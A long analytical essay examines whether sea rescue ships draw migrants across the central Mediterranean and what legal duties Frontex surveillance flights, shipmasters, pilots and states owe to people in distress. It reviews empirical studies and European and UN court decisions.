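The timing of the switch to dinghies does not fit the theory well either. In the 164 days before Mare Nostrum, 11 percent of people crossed in inflatables. During Mare Nostrum the share was 6 points higher, which could be chance. In Triton's first six months it was 30 points higher, even though state ships had pulled back to within 30 nautical miles of Italy and most charities had not yet arrived. Smugglers may have needed time to stock up, since imports of rubber boats to countries on the way to Libya rose about fivefold in 2014 and 2015. But this evidence suggests that the largest state rescue operation did little to change which boats smugglers used while it lasted.

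Operation Sophia may also explain the use of dinghies. Its crews destroyed at least 545 smugglers' boats between 2015 and 2018, and smugglers who expect to lose a boat will buy a cheap one. The mission's commander wrote in a confidential report that wooden boats had become "a less economic option". Cusumano and Villa add that dinghies fell from 82 percent of boats in 2016 to 67 percent in 2017, while the charities' share of rescue operations rose from 25 to 37 percent.

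In August 2017 an Italian code of conduct pushed most charity ships away from Libyan waters, and Deiana and colleagues treat this as a second test of their theory. Crossings dropped sharply, and the share of inflatables fell from about 80 to about 40 percent. That fits the theory, but departures had already begun to fall in mid-July, before the code took effect. Around the same time, Italy was offering Libyan militias money to stop boats leaving, and the EU banned exports of inflatables to Libya. The study's count of crossings also leaves out the growing number of people whom Libyan patrols caught.

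The authors say their results do not mean that governments should cut back rescue. They think rescue probably left migrants better off overall, and they would rather restrict the supply of rafts and open more legal routes.

### Predicting crossings without rescue

Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, tried to estimate how many people would have crossed without the ships. They trained a statistical model on the months before each change in rescue policy, relating crossings to conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates, weather, disasters and air travel between Africa and Europe. They then used the model to predict crossings in the months after each change and compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

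They counted arrivals, deaths and people forced back to Libya or Tunisia, so a boat did not disappear from their data because a patrol caught it. They tested three changes:

- **Mare Nostrum, from October 2013.** Crossings were slightly above the prediction in spring and summer 2014, but within the model's margin of error.
- **Charity rescue, from August 2014.** Crossings followed the prediction closely for almost two years. By mid-2017 they were lower than predicted, though not significantly.
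- **Libyan interceptions with EU support, from January 2017.** Crossings were lower than predicted.

This is good evidence against the idea that rescue ships caused the surge of 2014 to 2016, because the wars and economic troubles in the model predict much the same surge without the ships. It is weaker evidence that the ships had no effect. For Mare Nostrum, the model was based on only about three years of monthly figures, which included the fall of Gaddafi, so it could easily miss an increase of 10 or 20 percent.

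Another problem with the test of charity rescue is that its model was fitted to the months before August 2014, which include most of Mare Nostrum, when the navy was already rescuing people in large numbers. If the navy's ships had raised departures, the prediction would already include some of that increase, and the charities' ships would appear to add nothing.

Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues argue that finding an effect for Libyan interceptions shows that their method works. But this shows only that the method can detect a very large change, because monthly departures from Libya fell from nearly 17,000 to about 4,000 after July 2017. A model could detect that drop and still miss a much smaller rise caused by rescue ships.

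Deiana and colleagues report that the death rate was higher when more rescue ships were at sea, while Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues find that it was lower and steadier in the years of rescue operations than before or after.

### Do boats leave when charity ships are nearby?

From 2019, charity ships were the only vessels off Libya that regularly rescued people and took them to Europe. This let Cusumano and Villa compare departures on days with and without a charity ship there, over roughly a year to January 2020. After adjusting for temperature, wind, the day of the week and political stability in Libya, they found somewhat fewer departures when a charity ship was present, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Sea rescue NGOs*, their 2019 paper, had also found no relationship in monthly data going back to 2014.

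Taken at face value, the study's daily estimate rules out an increase in departures of more than about 10 percent. That increase would cancel out the benefit of the ships only if they cut the death rate by less than a tenth, say from 2 percent to 1.82 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the study used three-day averages, so neighbouring days share much of the same data. The charities also chose when to sail, possibly for reasons the study doesn't capture.

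Newer work, by contrast, suggests that rescue ships can increase departures. *When Risk and Rescue Matter* (Langlotz 2025) combined detailed records of boats and charity rescues with an experiment in Nigeria. More people left North Africa on days when more charity ships were available for reasons unrelated to migration. Telling Nigerians about rescue at sea changed how dangerous they thought the crossing was, but not whether they intended to migrate. The paper suggests that smugglers were competing for customers by offering a safer trip.

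A same-day increase in departures may only mean that people left sooner. If a smuggler sends 300 people on Tuesday instead of Friday because a rescue ship has arrived, Tuesday's departures jump but the monthly total stays the same. This timing could even save lives, since the boats leave when someone is there to help.

Timing probably doesn't explain everything, though. *Rescue on Stage* (Battiston, 2022) used the locations of all rescues of people coming from Libya between 2014 and 2017, and found that a more humanitarian rescue policy led to more crossing attempts later. It also found that tougher border control made the crossing deadlier. These are the two opposing effects in the numerical example, and the net effect depends on their relative size.

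### The chance of reaching Europe

A rescue ship that takes people to Italy makes them less likely to drown and more likely to reach Europe. Either effect could encourage more people to cross, and most studies of rescue cannot separate the two.

*Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* estimates that when the chance of reaching Europe falls from 90 to 50 percent because Libyan patrols are catching more boats, monthly attempts fall from about 14,600 to 3,400. The study calls this chance the "rescue probability", which can mislead because people whom Libyan crews take back alive count as not rescued. The estimate is rough, since the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in crossings and some of the fall may be due to militias stopping people before they left.

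Still, a drop of that size suggests that people care a great deal about whether they will reach Europe. The risk of drowning on this route has mostly been between 1 and 5 percent, so it could never have changed the odds of arriving as much as the patrols did. In an experiment with 989 men in Senegal, Beber, Ebert and Sievert (2026) found that the men were much less inclined to migrate irregularly if Europe would process their asylum claims outside its borders. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people care more about where they end up than about who picks them up.

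Smugglers also adapted to the patrols. *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* estimates that once Libyan forces caught close to 60 percent of people, smugglers preferred rubber boats carrying 50 people or fewer to boats carrying more than 100, because small boats were more likely to get past the patrols. Those boats had to travel further before anyone could rescue them. Removing rescue ships and adding patrols therefore also changes which boats people use, and the change is not necessarily an improvement.

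### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | What it measures | Effect on departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deiana and colleagues | Months before and after Mare Nostrum began, to 2017 | How strongly waves reduce daily crossings | Increase, size not given |
| Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues | Actual and predicted crossings, 2011–2020 | Monthly attempts, including interceptions | None detected |
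| Cusumano and Villa | Days with and without charity ships, 2019–20 | Daily departures from Libya | None detected |
| Langlotz | More and fewer charity ships | Same-day departures | Increase |
| Battiston | More and less humanitarian rescue policy, 2014–17 | Later crossing attempts | Increase |

Several of these results can be true at once. Ships may affect which day a boat leaves without changing the monthly total. Rescue may have affected departures more in 2015, when nearly everyone rescued went to Italy, than in 2019, when a Libyan patrol was often just as likely to arrive. A modest increase in departures could be visible in detailed daily records but not in a monthly series that varies by thousands.

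Rescue ships near Libya probably affected when boats left and encouraged some extra people to cross, but wars, poverty and conditions in Libya probably explain most of the rise in crossings. None of these studies shows that departures grew enough to cancel out the lives saved. Showing that would require estimates of both the extra departures and the fall in the death rate for the same ships and months.

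### Would the same argument count against surveillance flights?

The pull-factor argument holds that faster rescue encourages people to cross. If that is right, it should not matter much whether a lookout on a ship or a camera on a plane makes the rescue faster. Frontex's flights should then attract people too, if they help to rescue as many people as the agency says. Leggeri gave his warning about ships in 2017, the year Frontex's own regular flights began.

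Surveillance flights probably attract fewer people than rescue ships would, though they probably also save fewer. A ship waiting 20 miles off Libya shortens the journey, so smugglers can save on fuel and use a worse boat. A plane shortens it only if a ship is close enough to respond. Smugglers can also plan around a ship they can see on a tracking website, but even if they can see a plane, they can't know who will come.

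The bigger difference is where people end up. Passengers are more likely to reach Europe if a sighting brings the Italian Coast Guard, whereas a Libyan patrol boat takes them back to Libya. Going by the estimates in *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea*, flights that lead mostly to interceptions would reduce departures. A government can therefore consistently oppose rescue ships because they encourage crossings and support the flights because it expects them to get people sent back to Libya. But if it supports the flights because they save lives and bring people to safety, it has to explain why encouraging crossings is a reason to reject ships but not planes.

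## Does the law oblige those who see a boat from the air to rescue it?

The law also requires less of pilots than of shipmasters. A shipmaster who learns that people are in distress must go and help them. A pilot who sees them must report them, keep them in sight for as long as possible and follow a rescue centre's instructions, but usually has no further duty. A government that replaces a frigate with a plane therefore has fewer duties to the people it finds, even if it finds more of them.

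Human Rights Watch sees the flights as an attempt by the EU to remove itself "physically and legally" from its responsibilities. The flights clearly keep the EU at a physical distance, but lawyers disagree about how much they reduce its legal responsibility.

### What shipmasters must do

Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to impose two duties on the masters of ships that fly their flag. A master must help anyone found in danger of being lost at sea, and must go as fast as possible to people in distress on learning that they need help, unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship or the people on it. According to the law-of-the-sea judge Tomas Heidar, the duty applies to all vessels in all areas of the sea, so it covers naval ships as well as fishing boats.

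The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) directly requires a ship's master to respond to information "from any source" about people in distress. Lloyd's List reports that only special circumstances excuse a refusal, and that commercial reasons alone would probably not count. Neither treaty sets a penalty. The International Convention on Salvage puts much the same duty on every master and requires states to enforce it, so the punishment for ignoring a sinking boat depends on each country's law.

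Because the duty to rescue applies to information "from any source", every captain who hears a mayday from a Frontex plane and is able to help must set out. Frontex's decision whether to send a mayday therefore affects how many captains have a legal duty to help. An email to Tripoli doesn't reach nearby ships, so the captains of the two tankers and the supply ship near the wooden boat on 30 July 2021 had no duty to go unless someone else told them about it.

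### What pilots must do

In 1938, governments agreed a convention in Brussels on assistance to and by aircraft at sea, but it never came into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

The nearest equivalent today is ICAO's *Annex 12* (2024), the search and rescue rules of the UN's civil aviation body. A pilot who sees a vessel in distress must do the following, if possible and unless it would be unreasonable or unnecessary:

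- keep the vessel in sight until forced to leave or until the rescue centre no longer needs the aircraft there
- work out its position
- report its type and condition, the number of people, their apparent state and the weather
- follow instructions from the rescue centre or air traffic control

Since 26 November 2026, the pilot must also report any other craft nearby that may be able to help. That could matter off Libya, because a crew that sees a charity ship near a sinking boat should now mention it to the rescue centre. The rule does not require the pilot to alert the ship.

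Under a separate rule, a pilot who needs to direct a ship to a vessel in distress must send the ship "precise instructions by any means at its disposal". If the radio fails, the pilot can circle the ship, fly low across its bow while rocking the wings, and head towards the vessel in distress.

This rule is relevant to the two Frontex maydays of July 2025 that left out the boats' course and speed. Frontex said international protocols require neither detail, and the annex doesn't list them among the things to report. But a position alone hardly gives a ship precise instructions for finding a moving boat. Frontex could reply that directing ships was the rescue centre's job.

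It is also unclear how far the annex binds Frontex's contractors. The annex is part of a civil aviation treaty that excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service, and a privately owned plane on a border patrol could arguably be classed either way.

### What states must do

The *International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue* (1979) puts the wider duty on governments. When a state's responsible authorities hear that someone "is, or appears to be, in distress at sea", they must take urgent steps to make sure help arrives. A state that has accepted responsibility for rescue in a region must use its rescue units and any other facilities available. Under the convention, a rescue service's resources include cooperating aircraft, so a plane can be part of a state's rescue effort even though its pilot has no duty to pick anyone up.

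Frontex copies its alerts about boats in the Libyan region to Italy, Malta and Tunisia. On a broad reading of the convention, each country that receives a copy must make sure someone helps, because the text refers to the authorities of "a Party" and not only to those in charge of the region. On a narrower reading, "responsible authorities" means those in charge of the region, and the other countries can wait for Tripoli to ask for help. *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022) finds that the rescue treaties do not clearly settle which state must step in. The broad reading makes more sense when the responsible centre is doing nothing, because on the narrower reading four governments could know about a sinking boat and only the inactive one would have a duty to send help.

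Even on the broad reading, the duty is one of conduct, according to Papachristodoulou's *The Exercise of State Power over Migrants at Sea* (2024). This means a state must make its best efforts with adequate means. A coast guard that promptly sends a suitable ship has met that duty even if the ship arrives too late.

### EU rules for Frontex flights

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 656/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out the most detailed rules. It covers sea surveillance that member states carry out under Frontex coordination, by aircraft as well as ships. A crew that has reason to believe a boat may be in trouble must promptly inform the rescue centre responsible for the area and put itself at that centre's disposal. Uncertainty about the boat's safety is enough to trigger this duty.

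The regulation also lists factors that crews must consider, including how seaworthy the boat is, how likely it is to reach its destination, how many people it carries for its type, whether it has enough fuel and water, whether anyone qualified is in command, and the weather forecast. Almost any smugglers' inflatable would do badly on several of these. In this respect the regulation is much closer to Human Rights Watch's broad test of distress than to Frontex's examples of when a mayday is justified.

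Crews must also take into account any request for help, although a request alone cannot settle the matter. This duty seems to conflict with Frontex's position that it cannot consider unverified messages from passengers. If passengers refuse help, as the Greek Coast Guard says those on the *Adriana* did, the crew must keep watching the boat and do whatever is necessary for the passengers' safety.

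But most of Frontex's sightings seem to fall outside these rules. The regulation defines a sea operation as a joint operation, pilot project or rapid intervention by member states, and it covers aircraft under a member state's responsibility. In 2025, more than nine in ten sightings connected with search and rescue came from flights outside joint operations. The regulation's wording doesn't appear to require Frontex to follow the rules on those flights. Frontex could follow them anyway, and its sighting reports cover many of the same points.

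Frontex's current founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1896 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives the agency a supporting role, which a European Union document on the proposal describes as "technical and operational assistance" for search and rescue. The previous law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2015)671*, treated rescue as part of border management when the need arose during border surveillance at sea, and the 2019 law kept that approach. Frontex therefore has to support rescues but doesn't have to run a rescue service or own a ship.

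| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 98 | States, which must bind their shipmasters | Masters go and help |
| SOLAS | Shipmasters | Go at full speed after hearing of distress from any source |
| Search and rescue convention | States | Make sure help arrives and coordinate it |
| ICAO's annex | States and, through them, pilots | Watch, report and follow instructions |
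| Regulation 656/2014 | Member states' ships and aircraft in Frontex-coordinated operations | Inform the responsible centre and be at its disposal |
| Regulation 2019/1896 | Frontex | Support rescue operations |

### Does it matter that a drone has no crew?

A surveillance drone is an aircraft, so its remote pilot has roughly the same duties as a pilot on board. Neither a drone nor the crew of a small plane could pull anyone out of the water. Erik Marquardt, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained to The Observer in 2019 that drones have no obligation to carry life-saving equipment or conduct rescues, but ICAO's rules for a pilot who comes across a vessel in distress don't require crewed planes to do either.

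One of those rules, that the pilot must keep the vessel in sight until forced to leave, is more demanding for a drone. A plane's crew will often have to return to base for fuel, but a drone pilot who leaves a boat after five hours would usually need some other reason, such as a second boat in danger.

*(No) Help in Sight* examines the harder legal problem of uncrewed ships. Article 98 places the duty to rescue on a ship's "master", and an uncrewed ship has no one aboard to fill that role. One solution is to treat the operator ashore as the master. The operator would then have to give whatever help the ship allows, perhaps standing by or dropping a raft, and could not refuse on the grounds that a rescue would endanger the crew. But if only a person on board can be a master, a government could avoid the duty by using ships without crews.

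*Naval robots and rescue* argues that when navies buy or design uncrewed vessels and aircraft for war at sea, countries should insist that these be able to contribute something to search and rescue. It starts from the Second Geneva Convention, which obliges warring parties to take "all possible measures" to find and collect shipwrecked sailors after a battle. No such rule exists for border drones, but the argument seems at least as strong in peacetime, when rescuers are not under fire.

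### When does watching people become control over them?

The rescue treaties mostly leave open how states must treat the people they find. Galani points out in *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue* that none of the law-of-the-sea treaties with a duty to assist contains human rights obligations. The European Convention on Human Rights does, but it protects only people within a state's "jurisdiction". Outside a state's territory, people have normally been within its jurisdiction only if it controlled either the area or the people.

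Suppose a European frigate and a European plane both find a boat 60 miles off Libya. If the frigate takes the passengers aboard, its government controls where they go, and the ban on sending people to places where they face torture clearly applies. If the plane's crew instead reports the boat and a Libyan crew picks up the passengers, no European official has physical contact with them.

In *The Raise of Consensual Containment* (2019), Moreno-Lax and Giuffré use the term "contactless control" for the way European governments pay, train and equip other countries to hold people back. In this way, the governments try to cut any legal link with those people. The two lawyers argue that the link survives when European support has a "decisive influence" on what happens, an idea they borrow from cases about Russia's support for separatists in Moldova. Their main example is the EU's 2016 deal with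 Turkey, after which arrivals in Greece fell from nearly 3,500 a day to 43. They say Turkey would not be stopping people on Europe's behalf without the deal.

The chapter is about money, training and migration deals, and its argument is harder to apply to surveillance flights. When Frontex emails a boat's position to Tripoli, the Libyan authorities can still choose to do nothing, and in 2025 Libyan crews seem to have picked up people after only about half of these notices. Europe's influence looks more decisive if the flights are counted together with its other support, including the patrol boats it donated and the crews it trained.

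In *The Architecture of Functional Jurisdiction* (2020), Moreno-Lax proposes a broader theory, in which a state has jurisdiction when it uses its "public powers", at home or abroad, in a way that gives it control over people's situation. The state need not physically control the people themselves.

Papachristodoulou applies similar reasoning to surveillance, arguing that jurisdiction begins once a state has been told about a boat and can directly and foreseeably affect the passengers' rights, whether by acting, failing to act or instructing someone else. Surveillance matters because officials learn about the danger while they can still respond. She compares this with the case of a climber who died in Slovakia while waiting for rescuers, in which the European Court of Human Rights said the duty to protect life can extend to emergency services that know of the danger. The comparison helps show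 why knowledge matters, but it doesn't settle jurisdiction, because Slovakia was dealing with an emergency on its own territory.

A UN expert on unlawful killings, whom Papachristodoulou quotes, similarly concluded that EU states have "sufficient functional control" to owe people in the Mediterranean an adequate rescue system, because they have chosen to watch the sea so closely.

Others, such as the scholar Jumbert, whom Papachristodoulou cites, argue that surveillance does not amount to actual control. The European Court of Human Rights also took a narrow view of jurisdiction in June 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *The End of ‘Contactless Control’ or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints?* (2025) criticises the ruling for letting European states evade responsibility.

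There are good reasons to be cautious about saying that a state owes human rights duties to anyone it is able to help. It might then owe them to anyone in danger whom its satellites could see. Such a rule could also reward governments for not looking, since one that flew no planes would learn about fewer boats.

Papachristodoulou's test partly answers the first objection, because it requires actual notice and a direct, foreseeable effect. It is less clear how the test would divide responsibility among four rescue centres that receive the same email. A country with a patrol boat two hours away has far more power over the outcome than one that can only forward the message. Her test describes that power better than a test of physical contact does, but it would need a workable way to tell these countries apart.

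Frontex has no ships, but it could have wider human rights duties at sea than the governments that withdrew theirs. Papachristodoulou notes that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU agencies, has no jurisdiction clause, although she accepts that its reach outside Europe remains uncertain. If the Charter does apply there, people intercepted after a Frontex sighting would not have to prove that the agency controlled them, but they would still have to show that it breached their rights.

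### Is it enough to tell Tripoli?

The text of Regulation 656/2014 gives Frontex good grounds for saying it must inform the Libyan rescue centre, at least in joint operations. It requires crews to inform the centre responsible for the region, and its preamble encourages planners to set up communication channels with non-EU rescue authorities.

But informing a rescue centre is only one part of a rescue. Under the search and rescue convention, a rescue includes delivering people to a place of safety, and Libya is not one. A crew can therefore meet its duty to report by emailing Tripoli, but the European governments copied in may still have to ensure a proper rescue. An agreement with Libya would not release them from their obligations. The regulation's preamble states this for non-refoulement, and an Italian court took the same view of the duty to assist, according to *(No) Help in Sight*.

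Regulation 656/2014 also forbids handing people over to the authorities of a country where they face a serious risk of torture or persecution, if the European governments involved know of the risk or ought to. It is doubtful that sending Tripoli a boat's position counts as "handing over", because the regulation also refers to landing people in a country, forcing them to enter it and taking them there, which all suggest that Europeans already have physical control of the people.

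Yet the same article bans officials from giving a non-EU country personal data about intercepted or rescued people if there is a serious risk of refoulement, so EU lawmakers understood that sharing information can itself expose people to harm. The ban probably doesn't cover a boat's position and a headcount, which are unlikely to count as personal data and concern people who haven't yet been intercepted. Still, it is odd to stop officials from giving the Libyan authorities the names of rescued people if they can give them the position a patrol needs to intercept a boat.

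Under the regulation, if a non-EU rescue centre does not respond, the crew must contact the host country's centre, unless another recognised centre is better able to take over. The regulation has no similar fallback for cases where a centre responds promptly and sends a crew to take people back to detention.

Frontex could often respect both the duty to report and the ban on refoulement, because neither stops it from also alerting nearby ships and asking a European centre to take over. The two duties conflict only when no one but a Libyan crew can arrive in time, and it seems very unlikely that human rights law would then require Frontex not to report the boat.

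### Responsibility for helping Libya

European governments could also be responsible for helping Libya to break the law, even if they never had the passengers under their control. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. A parallel set of articles covers international organisations such as the EU.

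Moreno-Lax and Giuffré note that aid can include training, money and even confidential information. It does not have to be essential, as long as it contributes significantly to the wrong, so it matters less that Libyan crews would have found some of the boats anyway. A position from the air could well be a significant contribution when a boat is far from the Libyan coast. That would be harder to prove if the Libyans already had the passengers' phone number, as they did for the dinghy of 30 July 2021.

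The second condition also seems possible to meet. Libya has not joined the Refugee Convention or the European Convention, but it is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as are the EU's member states. The covenant forbids torture and arbitrary detention and protects the right to leave a country. Moreno-Lax and Giuffré accept that states can restrict that right but argue that stopping nearly everyone from leaving cannot be proportionate.

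Lawyers disagree most about the first condition. The commission's commentary suggests that a state is responsible only if it intends its help to make the wrongful act easier. Moreno-Lax and Giuffré reply that the drafters considered wording about intent and left it out. They think a state should be responsible if it knows the facts and accepts a serious risk of abuse. On their reading, European officials would find it hard to claim they didn't know, because UN bodies have documented the abuse in Libya for years.

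If intent is necessary, Frontex has a much better defence. It can argue that it reports boats to save lives and regrets what happens afterwards. That defence is less convincing from governments that pay for and train the patrols. In the Malta Declaration of February 2017, EU leaders promised training and equipment for the Libyan Coast Guard and said they aimed to reduce migration and prevent departures.

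Moreno-Lax and Giuffré also consider whether European governments direct or control Libya's actions, which would make them responsible under Article 17. Article 17 normally requires detailed control of a particular operation or a concrete order. They argue that a deal can meet this test if the other country has no lawful way to carry it out. A Frontex notice on its own almost certainly does not meet it, because it contains the boat's position and description but no order to bring anyone back.

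## What have the courts decided?

Courts hold European governments responsible for people their own ships take aboard, but have been much less willing to do so when governments only see people, speak to them by phone or report them to Libya. In December 2025 the EU's highest court made it easier to sue Frontex, but the cases were about returns from Greece, not surveillance off Libya.

Where a case goes depends on whom it is against. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU has not joined the convention, so nobody can sue Frontex there. Claims against the agency go to the EU's own courts in Luxembourg, first to the General Court and then, on appeal, to the Court of Justice. People can also complain about a state to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor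 whether states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee's decisions have authority, but governments can ignore them more easily than a court judgment.

| Case | What it was about | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsi Jamaa, 2012 | Italian ships took people back to Libya | Italy | Italy broke the convention |
| A.S. and others, 2021 | A boat sank in 2013 after its passengers had phoned Rome | Italy and Malta | Italy violated the right to life; complaint against Malta inadmissible |
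| Naass and Sea-Watch, 2024 | Frontex kept the records of a surveillance flight secret | Frontex | Sea-Watch won on some photographs only |
| S.S. and others, 2025 | A Libyan crew took over a rescue in 2017 | Italy | Inadmissible |
| WS and others, 2025 | Frontex coordinated a flight that took a family from Greece to Turkey | Frontex | Back to the General Court |
| Hamoudi, 2025 | Greek officers allegedly put a man back out to sea | Frontex | Back to the General Court |

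### Italy takes people back to Tripoli

On 6 May 2009, Italian police and coast guard vessels stopped three boats carrying about 200 people, 35 nautical miles south of Lampedusa and inside Malta's search and rescue region. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012), the Italians moved the passengers onto military ships, confiscated their belongings and identity papers, and sailed for ten hours to Tripoli, where they handed everyone to the Libyan authorities. The passengers said nobody had told them where they were going.

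Eleven Somalis and 13 Eritreans from the boats sued Italy. The government said it had rescued the passengers on the high seas and had exercised only minimal control over them. All 17 judges disagreed. The ships belonged to the Italian armed forces and had all-Italian military crews, so from boarding until the handover the passengers were under Italy's "continuous and exclusive" control and therefore within its jurisdiction.

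In *Returning migrants to Libya without examining their case* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had exposed the migrants to ill-treatment in Libya and to the risk that Libya would send them on to Somalia or Eritrea. It also found that Italy had expelled them as a group, without examining each person's situation, and had given them no way to challenge the decision. The court ordered Italy to pay each of them €15,000.

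Italy's interior minister had defended the returns by saying that they saved lives at sea, discouraged smugglers and had cut landings in May 2009 to a fifth of the previous year's number. The judges accepted that governments were under pressure, but held that neither this pressure nor Italy's agreements with Libya excused sending anyone to face torture or inhuman treatment. They also held that Italy knew, or should have known, how Libya treated migrants, because reliable organisations had already reported it. Such reports have continued for many years since, so a European authority could hardly claim today that it did not know.

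But what a state knows about conditions in Libya matters to the European Court of Human Rights only once the state has jurisdiction. The judgment quotes an Italian law that treats Italian ships on the high seas, and Italian aircraft in international airspace, as Italian territory. That law helps people aboard an Italian ship, but not people whom a pilot sees from above. If Italy had sent a plane in 2009 and called a Libyan patrol boat, the same passengers might have ended up in the same prisons, and the judges' reasoning about control would not have covered them.

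### A Libyan crew takes over a rescue

Something much closer to that happened on 6 November 2017. A rubber boat carrying about 150 people sent a distress call to the rescue centre in Rome from 33 nautical miles north of Tripoli. Rome asked all nearby ships to help and also asked the Libyan centre to take charge. The *Sea-Watch 3* offered to direct the rescue, but the Libyans chose the *Ras Jadir*, the patrol boat that later caught the wooden boat on 30 July 2021.

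Survivors said the *Ras Jadir* caused a swell as it approached, and that people drowned. They said its crew handed out no life jackets, beat people with ropes and threatened them with weapons. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a French military ship, an Italian navy helicopter and an aircraft from Operation Sophia reached the scene but did not take part in the rescue. Queen Mary University of London's *Seminal case on 'pullback' policy submitted by Professor Violeta Moreno-Lax* says at least 20 people died. The *Sea-Watch 3* rescued 59, and the Libyans took 47 back.

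Moreno-Lax, whose theory of jurisdiction would cover control from a distance, brought the case to the European Court of Human Rights for a group of survivors. The survivors argued that Italy had put them at risk by leaving the rescue to the *Ras Jadir*, and that they came under Italian jurisdiction when Rome took their call and began coordinating. Italy replied that the boat was in Libya's search and rescue region, although Libya did not formally establish that region until 2018.

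In June 2025 the judges unanimously declared the case, S.S. and Others v. Italy, inadmissible. They held that starting a rescue, which the law of the sea required Italy to do, did not give it control over the passengers. An action that affects people abroad does not by itself bring them within a state's jurisdiction. The survivors had cited an earlier case in which a state's criminal investigation created a jurisdictional link, but the judges thought a rescue call was different.

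The European Court of Human Rights ruled the case inadmissible in its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025), but the judges were evidently uneasy about the result. They warned that if governments outsource migration control, there may be areas of the sea where nobody can enforce people's rights. They stressed that the rules on rescue, refugees and state responsibility still applied, even though the court had no power to enforce them.

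Lawyers disagree about whether the survivors could have won. Spijkerboer (2025), in *Disneyland Strasbourg*, argues that the outcome followed from the court's earlier decisions. EU Law Analysis' *A sound legal argument but wrong medium* (2025) argues that the legal argument was good but that an incident from May 2017 would have been a stronger test, because such cases need clear evidence of control and causation. The facts give this view some support, since Rome had called on every ship in the area as well as the Libyans, and a charity ship rescued many of the passengers. But Allinson, in *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths*, stresses that Rome gave the Libyans command.

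The decision makes it very hard to challenge surveillance flights in Strasbourg. Rome had heard from the passengers directly, alerted ships and asked Libya to take over, and it still had no jurisdiction. A government whose drone operator emails a boat's position to Tripoli has done less. To win, survivors would probably need evidence of more direct control, such as European officers directing a Libyan crew during a chase. Giving a position, as the pilot of Falcon 1 did in September 2026, falls well short of that.

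### The shipwreck of 11 October 2013

The UN Human Rights Committee had reached nearly the opposite conclusion four years earlier. Its case concerned the second of the two shipwrecks that led Italy to launch Mare Nostrum. More than 200 people drowned, about 60 of them children. Passengers had phoned the Rome centre several times as the boat took on water. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue region, so Rome referred the emergency to Malta, although the Italian navy ship *Libra* was only about an hour away. The *Libra*'s crew received orders to help only when it was too late.

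Four survivors who had lost relatives complained about both countries. The committee decided in 2021 that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to respond promptly and had not properly investigated the deaths. The committee thought Malta also had jurisdiction, but declared the complaint against Malta inadmissible because the survivors had not first gone to the Maltese courts.

The committee reasoned that the people on the boat were in a "special relationship of dependency" with Italy because they had contacted the Rome centre, Italy had legal duties to people in distress, and its decisions directly affected whether they lived. As *Rethinking jurisdiction in international human rights law in rescue operations at sea* explains, the committee also relied on its 2018 guidance on the right to life, in which it told states to protect people in distress at sea in line with their rescue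 obligations. Several members dissented.

This reasoning suits surveillance much better than the Strasbourg court's. People in a boat may not know that a drone has seen them, but they depend on whoever operates it as much as if they had phoned for help. It is harder to say whether a sighting alone is enough. Italy had received repeated calls from the passengers and had a warship nearby, and a future committee could decide that both were essential.

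The committee can't hear complaints against Frontex, because only states have joined the covenant. Someone intercepted after a Frontex flight could still complain about Italy or Malta, which receive copies of the agency's alerts and have ships. That complaint would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if a European vessel could have reached the boat in time. A case based on the same facts would probably fail in Strasbourg.

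### Did Frontex have its own duty to check?

For years Frontex answered claims for compensation by saying that member states made the decisions and it only supported them. The Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in WS and Others v Frontex.

The case began with a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October, a Frontex-coordinated flight took them to Turkey. They fled to Iraq because they feared that Turkey would send them back to Syria.

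The parents complained to Frontex in January 2017, and the agency's Fundamental Rights Officer did not close the case until October 2020. The family then sued for about €136,000. To win damages from an EU body, a claimant must show that the body seriously breached a rule meant to protect individuals, that the claimant suffered actual harm, and that the breach caused the harm directly enough.

The General Court dismissed the claim in September 2023 because it found no causal link between Frontex's conduct and the harm claimed. It said that only Greece could decide on asylum and return, while Frontex provided technical and operational help. It also treated the family's move to Iraq as their own choice.

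In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned most of that judgment. Its *Judgment of the Court* (2025) accepts that Frontex could not decide whether Greece was right to return the family, but holds that the agency had to check that Greece had issued a written return decision for every passenger. Greece had sent Frontex only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show that any of them had received one.

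The judges also held that Greece's responsibility for a flight does not rule out Frontex's. They found that the family's move to Iraq did not necessarily break the causal link, and that the General Court should have asked whether moving was a reasonable response for a vulnerable family afraid of being sent to Syria.

Frontex may still win. Nine years after the flight, the General Court has yet to decide whether the agency's failings caused the family's losses. Frontex's conduct must be the "determining cause", so it is not enough that the losses would not have happened without it. The judges did not rule on whether Frontex and Greece might each owe the full amount, because the family raised that argument too late. By the time of the ruling, Greece had agreed to pay the family €76,500, including costs, to settle their separate case in Strasbourg.

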